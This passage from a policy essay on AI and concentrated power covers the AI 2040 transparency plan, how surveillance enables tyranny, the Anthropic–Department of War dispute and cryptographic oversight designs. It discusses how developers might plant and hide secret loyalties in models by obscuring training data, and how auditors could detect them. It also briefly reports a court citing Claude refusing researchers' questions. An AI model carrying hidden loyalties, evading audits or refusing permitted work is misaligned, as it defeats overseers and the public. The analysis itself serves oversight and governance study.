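Other companies could copy the leader's published methods, but publication would not give them more computing power. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander cites the team's forecast that under the plan there would be about ten AI companies by 2035, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. With identical methods, a company with a quarter of the leader's computing power would need a year for a training run that takes the leader three months. It could still catch up because the deal also caps AI capabilities, and the leader could not advance past the cap.

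The team also expects publication to discourage companies from inventing faster methods, since competitors could copy them at once. However, many researchers like to publish. According to a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, co-author Romeo Dean has conceded that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation.

The strongest case for publication is that it would guard against secret loyalties. American and Chinese monitors would track every step in the training of each leading model, and anyone could follow the record. The team thinks this would practically end the threat. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at the testing organisation METR, claims more cautiously that loyalties would become much harder to insert.

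The evaluator, who had just finished a review of risks at leading AI companies, describes how little outsiders can see now. METR had to show in advance why each question mattered. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked. METR could not ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of the evaluator compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

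Total transparency would be far better than this, but a dishonest developer could still hide evidence in the part of the training data that stays in the opaque database. Auditors have had most success in finding planted loyalties when they could examine the training data, so the developer might try to have the incriminating examples classed as sensitive. Outsiders could respond by testing copies of the model from before and after each stage of training and investigating any stage where its behaviour changed suddenly. The developer also couldn't predict which tests rivals and academics might run, so trying to hide a loyalty this way would be very risky.

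A public record would also make it hard for a government to have a model secretly retrained to remove its ethical safeguards, as happens in Fisher's story about the general. Defence ministries would surely ask for an exemption, and if they got one, the record would omit the systems that matter most in a coup.

Publication could also help courts and voters judge the regulators. Suppose a company complains that an agency is punishing it for its politics, and the agency says the company's new model is dangerous. A judge would now have to rely largely on those two parties for the technical facts. If the research were public, independent experts could say whether the agency's concerns were reasonable.

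Opening research to public view only helps where a judge can overrule the government. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan overlooks how AI could concentrate power further in China's party-state. A Chinese citizen might be able to read exactly how a developer had trained a model to favour the party, but have no court that would act on it.

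Even a well-meaning regulator could struggle to keep up. One commenter on the announcement imagined an American agency with 200 staff that receives complaints about a suspiciously capable Indian model, a biased European one, a Brazilian one that is too persuasive, and an ocean data centre that harms fish. Fifty of the staff joined because of that last issue. By the time the agency makes any progress with Indian regulators, companies elsewhere have copied the Indian model's technique. AI assistants could help sort the complaints, but elected leaders would still have to decide which ones were worth a dispute with another country.

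### What publication would cost

The main drawback the team accepts is that research could leak to hidden projects. To limit these leaks, it would have regulators hold back the discovery of new algorithms, so that there is less to leak. Critics on the announcement page pointed out that nobody can withdraw a published method, and that new methods might make older models that people have already downloaded much more dangerous.

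One of them feared that somebody would discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make the chip inventory useless. This critic would restrict advanced research to people with security clearance, and station Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another commenter answered that both governments would then know the algorithm, and each could use it without telling the other. This is a good objection where concentration of power is concerned, because secrecy would leave the technology with two governments. But publication would make it available to everyone, including the mass murderers Bostrom worries about. The plan avoids both outcomes only if regulators stop the research before anyone makes the discovery.

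The team also expects some "safety theater". A company that could not hide its test results might avoid tests that could embarrass it. This seems a smaller problem, because outsiders could buy computing time and run those tests themselves.

Opposition is a bigger obstacle. The leading companies would lose much of their advantage over competitors, and the US government would give up part of its lead over China. The METR evaluator calls total transparency "a very tall order" and expects the world to settle for outside audits. The plan has some support within the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz's survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak as saying he loves the push for transparency and wider access, though he doesn't agree with the whole plan. *AI 2040* puts the chance that governments adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5% to 20%.

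### Disputes and private conversations

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, welcomes public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine but American regulators want to ban it, so the president and Xi Jinping shout at each other until they agree. The essay argues that agreements normally exist to replace this kind of contest, and that neither country would let its rival cripple its economy without clearer rules. Kokotajlo replied that he would welcome a better procedure, but that governments are still better off when they can see each other's research.

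The essay's other major objection is about privacy. To verify the deal, governments would tap the inference data centres, which could let them read almost anything people ask an AI. The plan allows some use without records but caps it at the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The equivalent of a further 100 million chips could run with partial privacy protection, and 100 billion with none. If all three limits were reached, fully private use would get about one millionth of the total computing power.

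Alexander replies that the controls apply to factories and data centres, much as American rules on addictive medicines apply to drug companies and pharmacies without creating a police state. He adds that AI companies already watch their users. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the killer's earlier conversations to the police. His comparison fits factory inspections but doesn't cover taps that can read what people write.

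Less intrusive equipment may be possible. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a design that would give inspectors coded fingerprints of the data instead of the data itself. Kokotajlo also said that the plan would still work with much more private use. If so, there is little reason to set the cap so low.

### If the two governments collude

The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before its release, criticised its "selective optimism" because readers can't easily tell which parts are hopes and which are forecasts. The assumption matters a great deal here because a safeguard against seizures of power has to work even when the president attempts one.

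A less scrupulous government could adopt only the parts of the plan that suit it. The plan would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030. Alexander concedes that a government might pass that ban without the requirement to publish algorithms, so that people would lose one source of independent AI and gain nothing in return. A commenter on the critical essay argued more generally that for every plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves it with the people carrying out the plan, who would prefer that version. Kokotajlo replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments sharing control would be far less bad than a single dictator.

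The commenter's argument applies better to some parts of the plan than to others. China would want American research to stay public because China is behind and because thousands of outside readers would help it catch American cheating. It has no similar reason to care whether Americans can talk to a chatbot in private, so the two governments could drop the privacy rules much more easily.

The AI 2040 plan accepts that secret loyalties could survive if Washington and Beijing colluded, since their monitors vouch for the public record. The two governments might not need to plan this. Suppose Chinese auditors notice that a US president is having military AI trained to obey him personally. They could publish the evidence to damage a rival, but if American auditors have similar evidence about Beijing, each side may keep quiet for as long as the other does.

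If auditors from India, Europe or elsewhere could enter American and Chinese sites and publish what they found, the two leaders could no longer protect each other by staying silent. The plan already involves other governments by placing data centres on their territory and giving them a say, though not a real vote. Washington and Beijing would have to agree to the audits early, before either had something to hide.

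## How surveillance can concentrate power

A monitoring system able to stop every plot against the public could also stop every challenge to the people who run it. People trying to restore democracy under a dictator have to meet in secret, send encrypted messages and sound out army officers, just as people plotting to overthrow a democracy do. Software could detect both groups equally well, and whoever controlled it would decide which group the police arrested.

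Bostrom accepts that better social control through surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay safe by remaining anonymous. A world government would increase the danger. If a bad ideology captured it, political progress could end everywhere, because no rival state would remain to show that another system works better.

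Surveillance could concentrate power in four ways. A ruler could take over a system that others had built for a good purpose, or officials could gradually extend it to new purposes. People who knew about the surveillance might censor themselves. It could also prevent the defections and uprisings that have removed rulers in the past.

### Taking over a finished system

Turnkey totalitarianism is a danger because a would-be dictator can take over a finished surveillance system instead of building one. Building one normally takes years of recruiting informers, compiling files and installing equipment, which gives opponents time to object. If the system is already in place, he only has to change the list of people it looks for. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined a country with compulsory cameras in every home that the police switch on only with a warrant. The police might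 follow that rule for many years, but the cameras would still be there when a less scrupulous government took office.

Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually complete paper register of the population for ordinary administrative purposes, and it recorded people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used it to find Jews. The Nazis murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians give several other reasons for the difference, such as the type of occupation government, but the Dutch resistance thought the records important enough to attack the Amsterdam registry with explosives in 1943.

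The risk also accumulates, because the system has to stay in safe hands under every future government. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone willing to misuse it gains control, the chance of this happening at least once is 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century.

### Adding new purposes

Even if no one seizes a surveillance system, its purpose can change through function creep, the gradual extension of a system to uses that its founders did not announce. This happens easily because most of the expense is in building the system, so adding another use costs little. The benefit of a new use is often easy to see, as when the police solve a murder, while the loss of privacy is spread thinly over millions of people.

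Singapore's government launched its contact-tracing programme, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and assured users that it would use the data only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021 ministers told parliament that the police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament limited police use to seven categories of serious crime.

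In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues collect more cases from democracies. Britain gave the bulk interception of communications a new legal basis in 2016, and in 2018 the European Court of Human Rights found that the earlier arrangements had violated people's rights. In the United States, federal agencies used facial recognition from military suppliers without proper authorisation. Amazon sold its Ring cameras for home security, then formed partnerships with more than 1,300 police forces. In 2024 it paused the tool that police used to request recordings. Barez and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a habit of exempting anything called "security" from normal democratic control.

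Courts and legislatures can sometimes reverse function creep. Singapore's parliament did so in part, and in 2020 a Dutch court stopped a secretive system for predicting welfare fraud. But someone outside the system first has to learn what it does, which is hardest in defence and intelligence.

Officials could particularly easily extend a system for detecting coups to cover strikes, protests and leaks, since governments often describe these as attempts to overthrow them. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024 and sent troops to parliament, he said he was protecting the country from "anti-state forces".

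### Watching people into silence

Surveillance can change what people do even if the police never arrest anyone. People may avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear that someone is watching, which is called a chilling effect. The legal scholar Jon Penney measured this effect in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how much internet data the agency collected. Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, before and after the revelations. Views had been rising, but they suddenly fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the estimate. Views of articles on less sensitive subjects did not fall similarly.

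Few of these readers can have expected the police to visit them for reading an encyclopedia. However, page counts can't show why any particular person stayed away, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In *Chilling Effects: Repression, Conformity, and Power in the Digital Age* (2025), Penney argues that fear of punishment only partly explains why surveillance has a chilling effect. People who feel watched also conform to what they think others expect. Bostrom likewise predicts that people who believed everything they said was on the record would stick to a bland, safe script. If this is right, a promise to arrest only real plotters would not remove the chilling effect, because people would still fear embarrassment and disapproval.

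The harm from surveillance can outlast the surveillance itself. By 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly 190,000 unofficial informers, more than one for every hundred people. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) separates the effects of this surveillance from other regional differences by comparing neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Conditions in these counties were otherwise similar, but the Stasi's district offices had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted strangers and public institutions less, and had lower incomes and higher unemployment.

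Low trust helps a ruler because people have to confide in others to organise a strike or report a minister's crime. Many protections against a coup also depend on individuals who speak up, such as an engineer who reports a secret loyalty or a legal officer who objects to an unlawful order. A surveillance system meant to expose plots could deter these people from speaking up.

### Stopping uprisings before they start

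When dictators lose power, it is often because a small protest grows, some soldiers refuse to fire on it, and officials change sides when they expect the ruler to lose. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on a few individuals. In a version of his example, a hundred people will each join a protest once enough others have joined. One person will protest alone, another needs one companion, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, and the rest join one by one. But if the police detain just the person who needed one companion, nobody joins the first protester. A government that could use surveillance to identify that person in advance would have little need for mass arrests.

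A ruler who doesn't know who might rebel has to keep most of the population reasonably content. The political scientist Xu Xu developed this argument in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) and tested it on Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times, comparing changes in counties that had adopted a system with changes in those that had not. After adoption, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu concludes that better information lets a dictatorship repress a few people instead of providing benefits to everyone, which leaves citizens worse off.

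In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on AI itself. They gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, then searched nearly three million government contracts for facial recognition purchases by the police and other security agencies. One city police department in Heilongjiang province had ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, most of the province's population.

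Local agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a quarter rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Other local changes might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers also estimated the effect using only the differences in unrest that came from the weather, which can bring hardship or keep crowds at home. This estimate was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

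It is hard to tell whether facial recognition reduces unrest, because agencies buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when the weather made unrest more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition than in places where they had bought less. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

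Agencies that bought more of the technology also later hired fewer police and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs. This is a small, early sign that rulers need fewer people who might refuse an order. The contracts strengthened the suppliers too. Two years after its first security contract in an area with above-average unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 49%. Such firms became three times as likely to start exporting, so governments elsewhere could buy technology that Chinese police budgets had helped to develop.

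Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and they studied local unrest, not attempts to remove the national leadership. Surveillance cannot always save a regime. East Germany's Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but on October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not fire. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The regime had plenty of information but could no longer count on people to act on it. A ruler with AI surveillance and a robot army might have both the information and forces that would act on it, so each technology makes the other much more dangerous.

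### Anthropic and the Department of War

Legal limits are the usual answer to these dangers. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense tested how well contracts and laws restrain a government that resists them.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes terms that allowed the defence department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

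On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply its models without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions and supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but objected that the law permits too much domestic surveillance. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, for the whole population. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT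 (2026), supported Anthropic in court with a brief on how widely the department and other agencies collect data.

The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). It argued that existing laws and military policies made Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary (Canadian Lawyer, *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*). It also objected in principle to a supplier having a say in military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had wanted the department to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. Thayer (2026) supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that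 a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

People who worry about concentrated power should take this argument seriously, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that could veto an army's operations would itself be very powerful. Anthropic's restrictions gave it much less power than that. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that they were only written terms. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

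On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The ruling did not end the exclusion, because the department had also designated the company under another law. Michael soon confirmed that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

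In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under FASCSA. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and that the majority did not think the law required hostile intent by the supplier. The majority's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had later resolved such problems.

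On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials, who argue that no company can promise safe products if the department may punish it for any safeguard the department dislikes. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant one because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

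The dispute gives little reason to rely on contracts, because one supplier's refusal can't restrain a customer with other suppliers. OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's demands. The law did restrain the government to some extent, as a judge ruled against the president within six months. But that ruling protects a company's right to criticise the government and does nothing for the people whose records the government can buy. Congress could protect those people by stopping agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed a bill to do this in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. Amodei did not accuse the department in his statement of having used Claude for mass surveillance, so the dispute was about what the government would be free to do later.

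### Would surveillance prevent more tyranny than it caused?

Bostrom hopes that a careful system built in calm times would forestall a worse one built in panic. This would reduce the risk of tyranny only if the careful system was much safer. If there is a 20% chance of a crisis that leads to a hasty system, and a hasty system ends in tyranny half the time, the risk of tyranny without the careful system is 10%. The careful system would exist whether or not a crisis came, so its own chance of ending in tyranny would have to be below 10%, making it more than five times as safe as the hasty one. If the chance of a crisis was 5%, it would have to be more than 20 times as safe.

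A surveillance system with careful limits would also have to keep them in a crisis. In 1978, after investigations had revealed years of spying on domestic critics, the US Congress required intelligence agencies to get a special court's approval for wiretaps inside the country. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some communications without that approval. The 1978 law did not prevent this programme, but it gave critics a clear rule to cite once newspapers exposed the programme in 2005. In 2008, Congress legalised much of what the agency had been doing.

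Bostrom also suggests that protection against mass destruction might be worth some extra risk of totalitarianism. If surveillance is instead meant to prevent a seizure of power, the risk it reduces and the risk it adds are of the same kind, so they can be compared directly.

Davidson very roughly estimates a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Suppose half of that risk comes from the government in office and half from outsiders, such as AI executives or army officers. If universal surveillance stopped 60% of the outsiders who would otherwise have succeeded, it would reduce the total risk by three percentage points. But the government would control the system and could use it to identify opponents and disloyal officers. If that raised the government's own chance of a successful power grab from 5% to 8%, the benefit would disappear. If three-quarters of the original risk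 came from the government, a rise from 7.5% to 9% would cancel the benefit.

Governments in office probably account for more than half of the danger. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt observe in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments have caused most breakdowns of democracy since the Cold War. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 42 countries becoming more autocratic, many of them current or former democracies.

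The calculation also treats all seizures of power as equally bad. A ruler with universal surveillance would be harder to remove, so a power grab that the system made possible would probably last longer than one it prevented would have. If it lasted twice as long, a rise from 5% to 6.5% would cancel the benefit in the first example. Any outsider who seized power despite the system would also inherit it.

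These numbers are only illustrations, but surveillance could do more good than harm only if it greatly hindered outsiders while hardly helping the government. A system the government controls is unlikely to do both.

The case for surveillance is stronger when the threat is engineered plagues or easily made nuclear bombs, which endanger rulers too. If a new technology created a 50% chance that civilisation would be devastated, and surveillance could reduce this to 10%, many people would reasonably accept a risk of tyranny a few percentage points higher. They might still refuse if the tyranny would be worldwide and permanent, since humanity could recover from losing 15% of its population.

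### Which kinds of monitoring are easiest to abuse?

Surveillance is most dangerous when it covers the people who would resist a power grab and its operator can act on the information without relying on anyone else. Universal surveillance by a state meets both conditions, because it covers every protester, journalist and junior officer, and the state also commands the police.

Monitoring only powerful people leaves the public alone, but a president who received the results could use them to find and remove generals, judges and ministers who might refuse an unlawful order. Independent monitors can also become too powerful. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years and kept secret files on politicians' private lives. Several presidents wanted to remove him, but none did. For this reason, no single agency should hold all the information about a country's leaders.

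Records of what officials and AI executives ask their AI systems to do mostly expose people who already have power, but records of everyone's conversations with chatbots come close to universal surveillance. People ask AI systems about their health, politics and legal problems, and opposition parties and campaign groups use the same systems to plan. A government with access to all of this could learn about a lawsuit or a strike before the organisers had told their own members.

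Counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use reveals almost nothing about individual citizens. The main danger of this kind of monitoring comes from hardware that lets a government switch off other people's computers. Publishing AI research is the hardest kind of monitoring to abuse for political control, because a ruler would learn only what everyone else could read.

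## Designs that limit what the watchers can do

Even narrow monitoring gives somebody access to other people's secrets, and several designs try to restrict what that person could do if they were dishonest. In one paragraph of his paper, Bostrom proposes structured transparency, which would require several parties' consent and limit what each can see. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system both effective and "somewhat resistant" to abuse, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is.

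### Who learns what

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, develop the idea in much more detail. They define a system as having structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. People wanted this long before computers. A secret ballot lets officials count votes without learning how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can check a suitcase for explosives without anyone opening it.

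Ordinary ways of sharing information do little to limit what watchers can do. Once someone has a copy of a record, the owner can't control what they do with it. Sharing one fact also often reveals others. A barman checking a customer's age on a driving licence can also read the name and address, and a detective looking for one suspect on a street camera sees everyone else who walked past. The usual remedy is a trusted overseer who sees everything and passes on only what others need. But the overseer then knows more than anyone else, and somebody has to watch the overseer. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem.

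Their framework has five parts. For a committee that checks a ministry's AI logs, they would mean the following:

- **Input privacy:** the computers that search the logs can't read them.
- **Output privacy:** the committee can't use the answer to work out anything else in the logs.
- **Input verification:** the committee can confirm that the logs really came from the ministry.
- **Output verification:** the committee can confirm that the computers ran the agreed search.
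- **Flow governance:** nobody can change these rules alone.

Privacy and verification normally conflict. A tax auditor, for example, has to read a company's accounts to check them. Cryptographers have developed tools that reduce this conflict, and all of those described below are in use somewhere.

| Tool | What it does | An existing use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing | Splits a key so that a set number of holders must cooperate to use it | Backing up the master key of the internet's address system | The holders can collude |
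| Secure multi-party computation | Lets several parties calculate a joint answer without showing one another their data | A study of pay gaps among Boston employers | The computers must exchange a great many messages |
| Homomorphic encryption | Lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted | Checking passwords against lists of stolen ones | Very slow for complicated tasks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that a statement is true and reveals nothing else | Some cryptocurrencies | Can't show that the underlying records are complete |
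| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that statistics reveal very little about any one person | The 2020 US census | No use for questions about one person |
| Secure enclave | Runs an approved program in a part of a chip that the chip's owner can't look into | Cloud computing | Researchers keep finding flaws |

A small example shows how secret sharing works. Suppose the key is 7. Someone picks a curve that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 2x + x², and gives each of five bodies one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) and (5, 42). Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three bodies can calculate where it crosses the axis. Two bodies can't, because whatever number they guess, some curve of this type crosses the axis there and passes through both of their points. Real systems use enormous numbers and a different arithmetic, so that two bodies learn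 nothing about the key. Whoever picks the curve also knows the key, so in a serious system the five bodies would generate the key jointly.

### A question about a suspected coup

Suppose a country stores encrypted copies of its ministries' AI logs outside the government. Five bodies hold shares of the key: the supreme court, the national audit office, the privacy regulator and two parliamentary committees, one of them led by the opposition. The audit office hears a rumour that someone in the defence ministry is using AI to plan the arrest of members of parliament.

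1. The audit office proposes a question: in the past 30 days, did anyone in the ministry ask an AI system to plan the detention of members of parliament?
2. The other bodies read the question and the program that will answer it. Three of the five approve.
3. The three bodies' computers search the logs together by secure multi-party computation. Nobody sees a log entry.
4. The bodies receive a yes or a no, and a register records that they asked.
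5. If the answer is yes, they ask a judge for permission to open the relevant entries.

In the third step, the bodies must never reassemble the key. If they pooled their shares, they could decrypt every log, and any of them could keep a copy of the key.

Under this design, a president acting alone can't search the logs to find out which officers have asked about their right to refuse orders. An analyst can't browse them idly, and a hacker who breaks into one body gets only a share that is useless on its own. If the answer is no, the ministry's lawful secrets stay protected, which removes its best excuse for refusing to take part.

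A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but 28 of them can be enough to single out one person among 250 million, since 2²⁸ is about 268 million. The first question might be whether the person is in the northern half of the country, the second whether they are in the eastern half of that, and so on. The five bodies therefore need a limit on the number of questions as well as on their content. A yes can also be wrong, for instance if the ministry was running a training exercise, so it should lead only to a closer look.

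### Captured bodies and dishonest programmers

A faction that controlled three of the bodies could ask any question it liked and block any question about itself. If each body had a 10% chance of falling under the faction's control, and these chances were independent, the faction would control at least three less than 1% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because a president whose party dominates parliament may choose the judges, the chief auditor and the privacy regulator within a few years.

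Requiring approval from four of the five bodies would make abuse harder, but any two bodies could then block an inquiry. Plotters who already hold office would probably control a couple of them, so three of five seems the better rule for detecting coups. How the country appoints the bodies matters even more. In the 1990s the US government planned to split the key to each Clipper chip, its device for reading encrypted calls, between two agencies, but both belonged to the executive branch and were under the same president.

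Even if all five bodies voted in good faith, a dishonest software team could write a program that answers no whenever the president's account is involved. Publishing the code would help, especially if each body had its own experts to examine it. A zero-knowledge proof could then show that the published program was the one that ran. Neither precaution would help if the ministry had used an unlogged server, because even a correct program would have no record to find.

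Bostrom acknowledges that people might subvert a well-meant system while building it, or discover its flaws only after a period of normal use. He adds that even a system that worked perfectly might inspire others to build surveillance systems without the same protections. Trask and colleagues point out that the tools enforce whatever flow of information their designers consider ideal, so one has to ask "ideal for whom?" A secret police force could use encryption to keep its own analysts from misusing files on dissidents and still arrest the dissidents.

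Five bodies can vote on occasional questions about a ministry, but they could not control the High-tech Panopticon this way, because it might raise 22 million false alarms a day. Showing each alarm to a hundred random citizens, as in Bostrom's variation, would take 2.2 billion viewings a day, more than one for every four people on Earth. The five bodies would instead have to approve the alarm software in advance and leave it running, which would give the real power to whoever updated it. Bostrom also mentions a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. The bodies could vote on each name, but a ruler who controlled three of them could list his opponents.

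Some police searches are narrow enough for these tools. In 2010 the FBI obtained more than 150,000 phone numbers from mobile phone masts near several bank robberies, to find a phone that had been near more than one of them. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later built a prototype that would have revealed only the numbers that appeared in several places. No government is known to run a national surveillance system in which independent bodies must use their shares of a key to approve each search.

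### Inspection equipment that rivals could accept

The most detailed designs of this kind are for monitoring chips, because rival states would expect each other to use inspection equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, and perhaps develop them together. The inspected country could scan the devices, take a random sample apart and supervise their manufacture. It could also disconnect them from the internet and limit how much data leaves the site.

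To test a model, inspectors could run a program that reports only "pass" or "fail". A model with a trillion one-byte weights contains eight trillion bits, and each test would reveal one bit, so inspectors could hardly steal the model this way. The inspectors would supply and guard the trusted computers on which they rerun a developer's work. The host country would control the area around the computers, search people as they leave and monitor the connection to the outside.

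O'Gara and colleagues propose that a chip's owner be told about every disclosure. They also want laws that define who may see the information and what officials may do with it, and that provide a right of appeal to a court. Another of their proposals is for chips to enforce the agreed rules themselves, without having to report to anyone. This protects privacy very well but, like licensing, could let one government switch off other people's computers. To guard against this, they suggest that chips accept only updates that several countries have approved.

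This joint control would stop a president from secretly adding a rule that shuts down an opponent's data centre. But one country could hold up an urgent security fix, and colluding governments could still approve a harmful rule. A milder option from Baker and colleagues seems safer. The chips would need licences to keep working, but the country under inspection would issue its own. Inspectors would monitor the messages used to issue them, so they would know about every licence but could not refuse any.

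Parts of these designs exist. NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have built or announced forms of confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves to let several parties run an agreed program on data they keep hidden from one another. The UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot to run private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Developers have also released a limited tool for certifying how a chip produced a model. In 2025, however, Baker and colleagues' list of things still to build included computers that rival states could jointly guard and suitable devices for intercepting data between chips.

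The existing hardware is also not secure enough for this purpose. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in the technologies that it and its competitor AMD make for confidential computing and related protections. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. AI models that are very good at finding flaws should help designers test new chips, but they will also help attackers break existing ones.

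### The record of American foreign-intelligence surveillance

Most limits on surveillance today are legal. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Its limits are an expiry date, rules on recording searches and a special court. But when an American writes to a foreigner under surveillance, the message enters the same database as the foreigner's other communications, and the FBI can search that database for the American without a judge's permission.

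The records have exposed serious abuse. According to Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a court opinion from April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. The FBI had looked up people arrested during the George Floyd protests and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Protesters and political donors are among the people that someone trying to seize power would most want to watch. Separately, an inspector general found seventeen significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. Locke Step argues that reviewers could find these errors only because the law required officials to submit sworn applications, whereas a database search leaves just a log entry.

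Since 2024 the law has required approval, a written justification and a record for searches about Americans. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a government fact sheet from March 2026 that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%, and an inspector general's figure of 98.6% for the year to April 2025.

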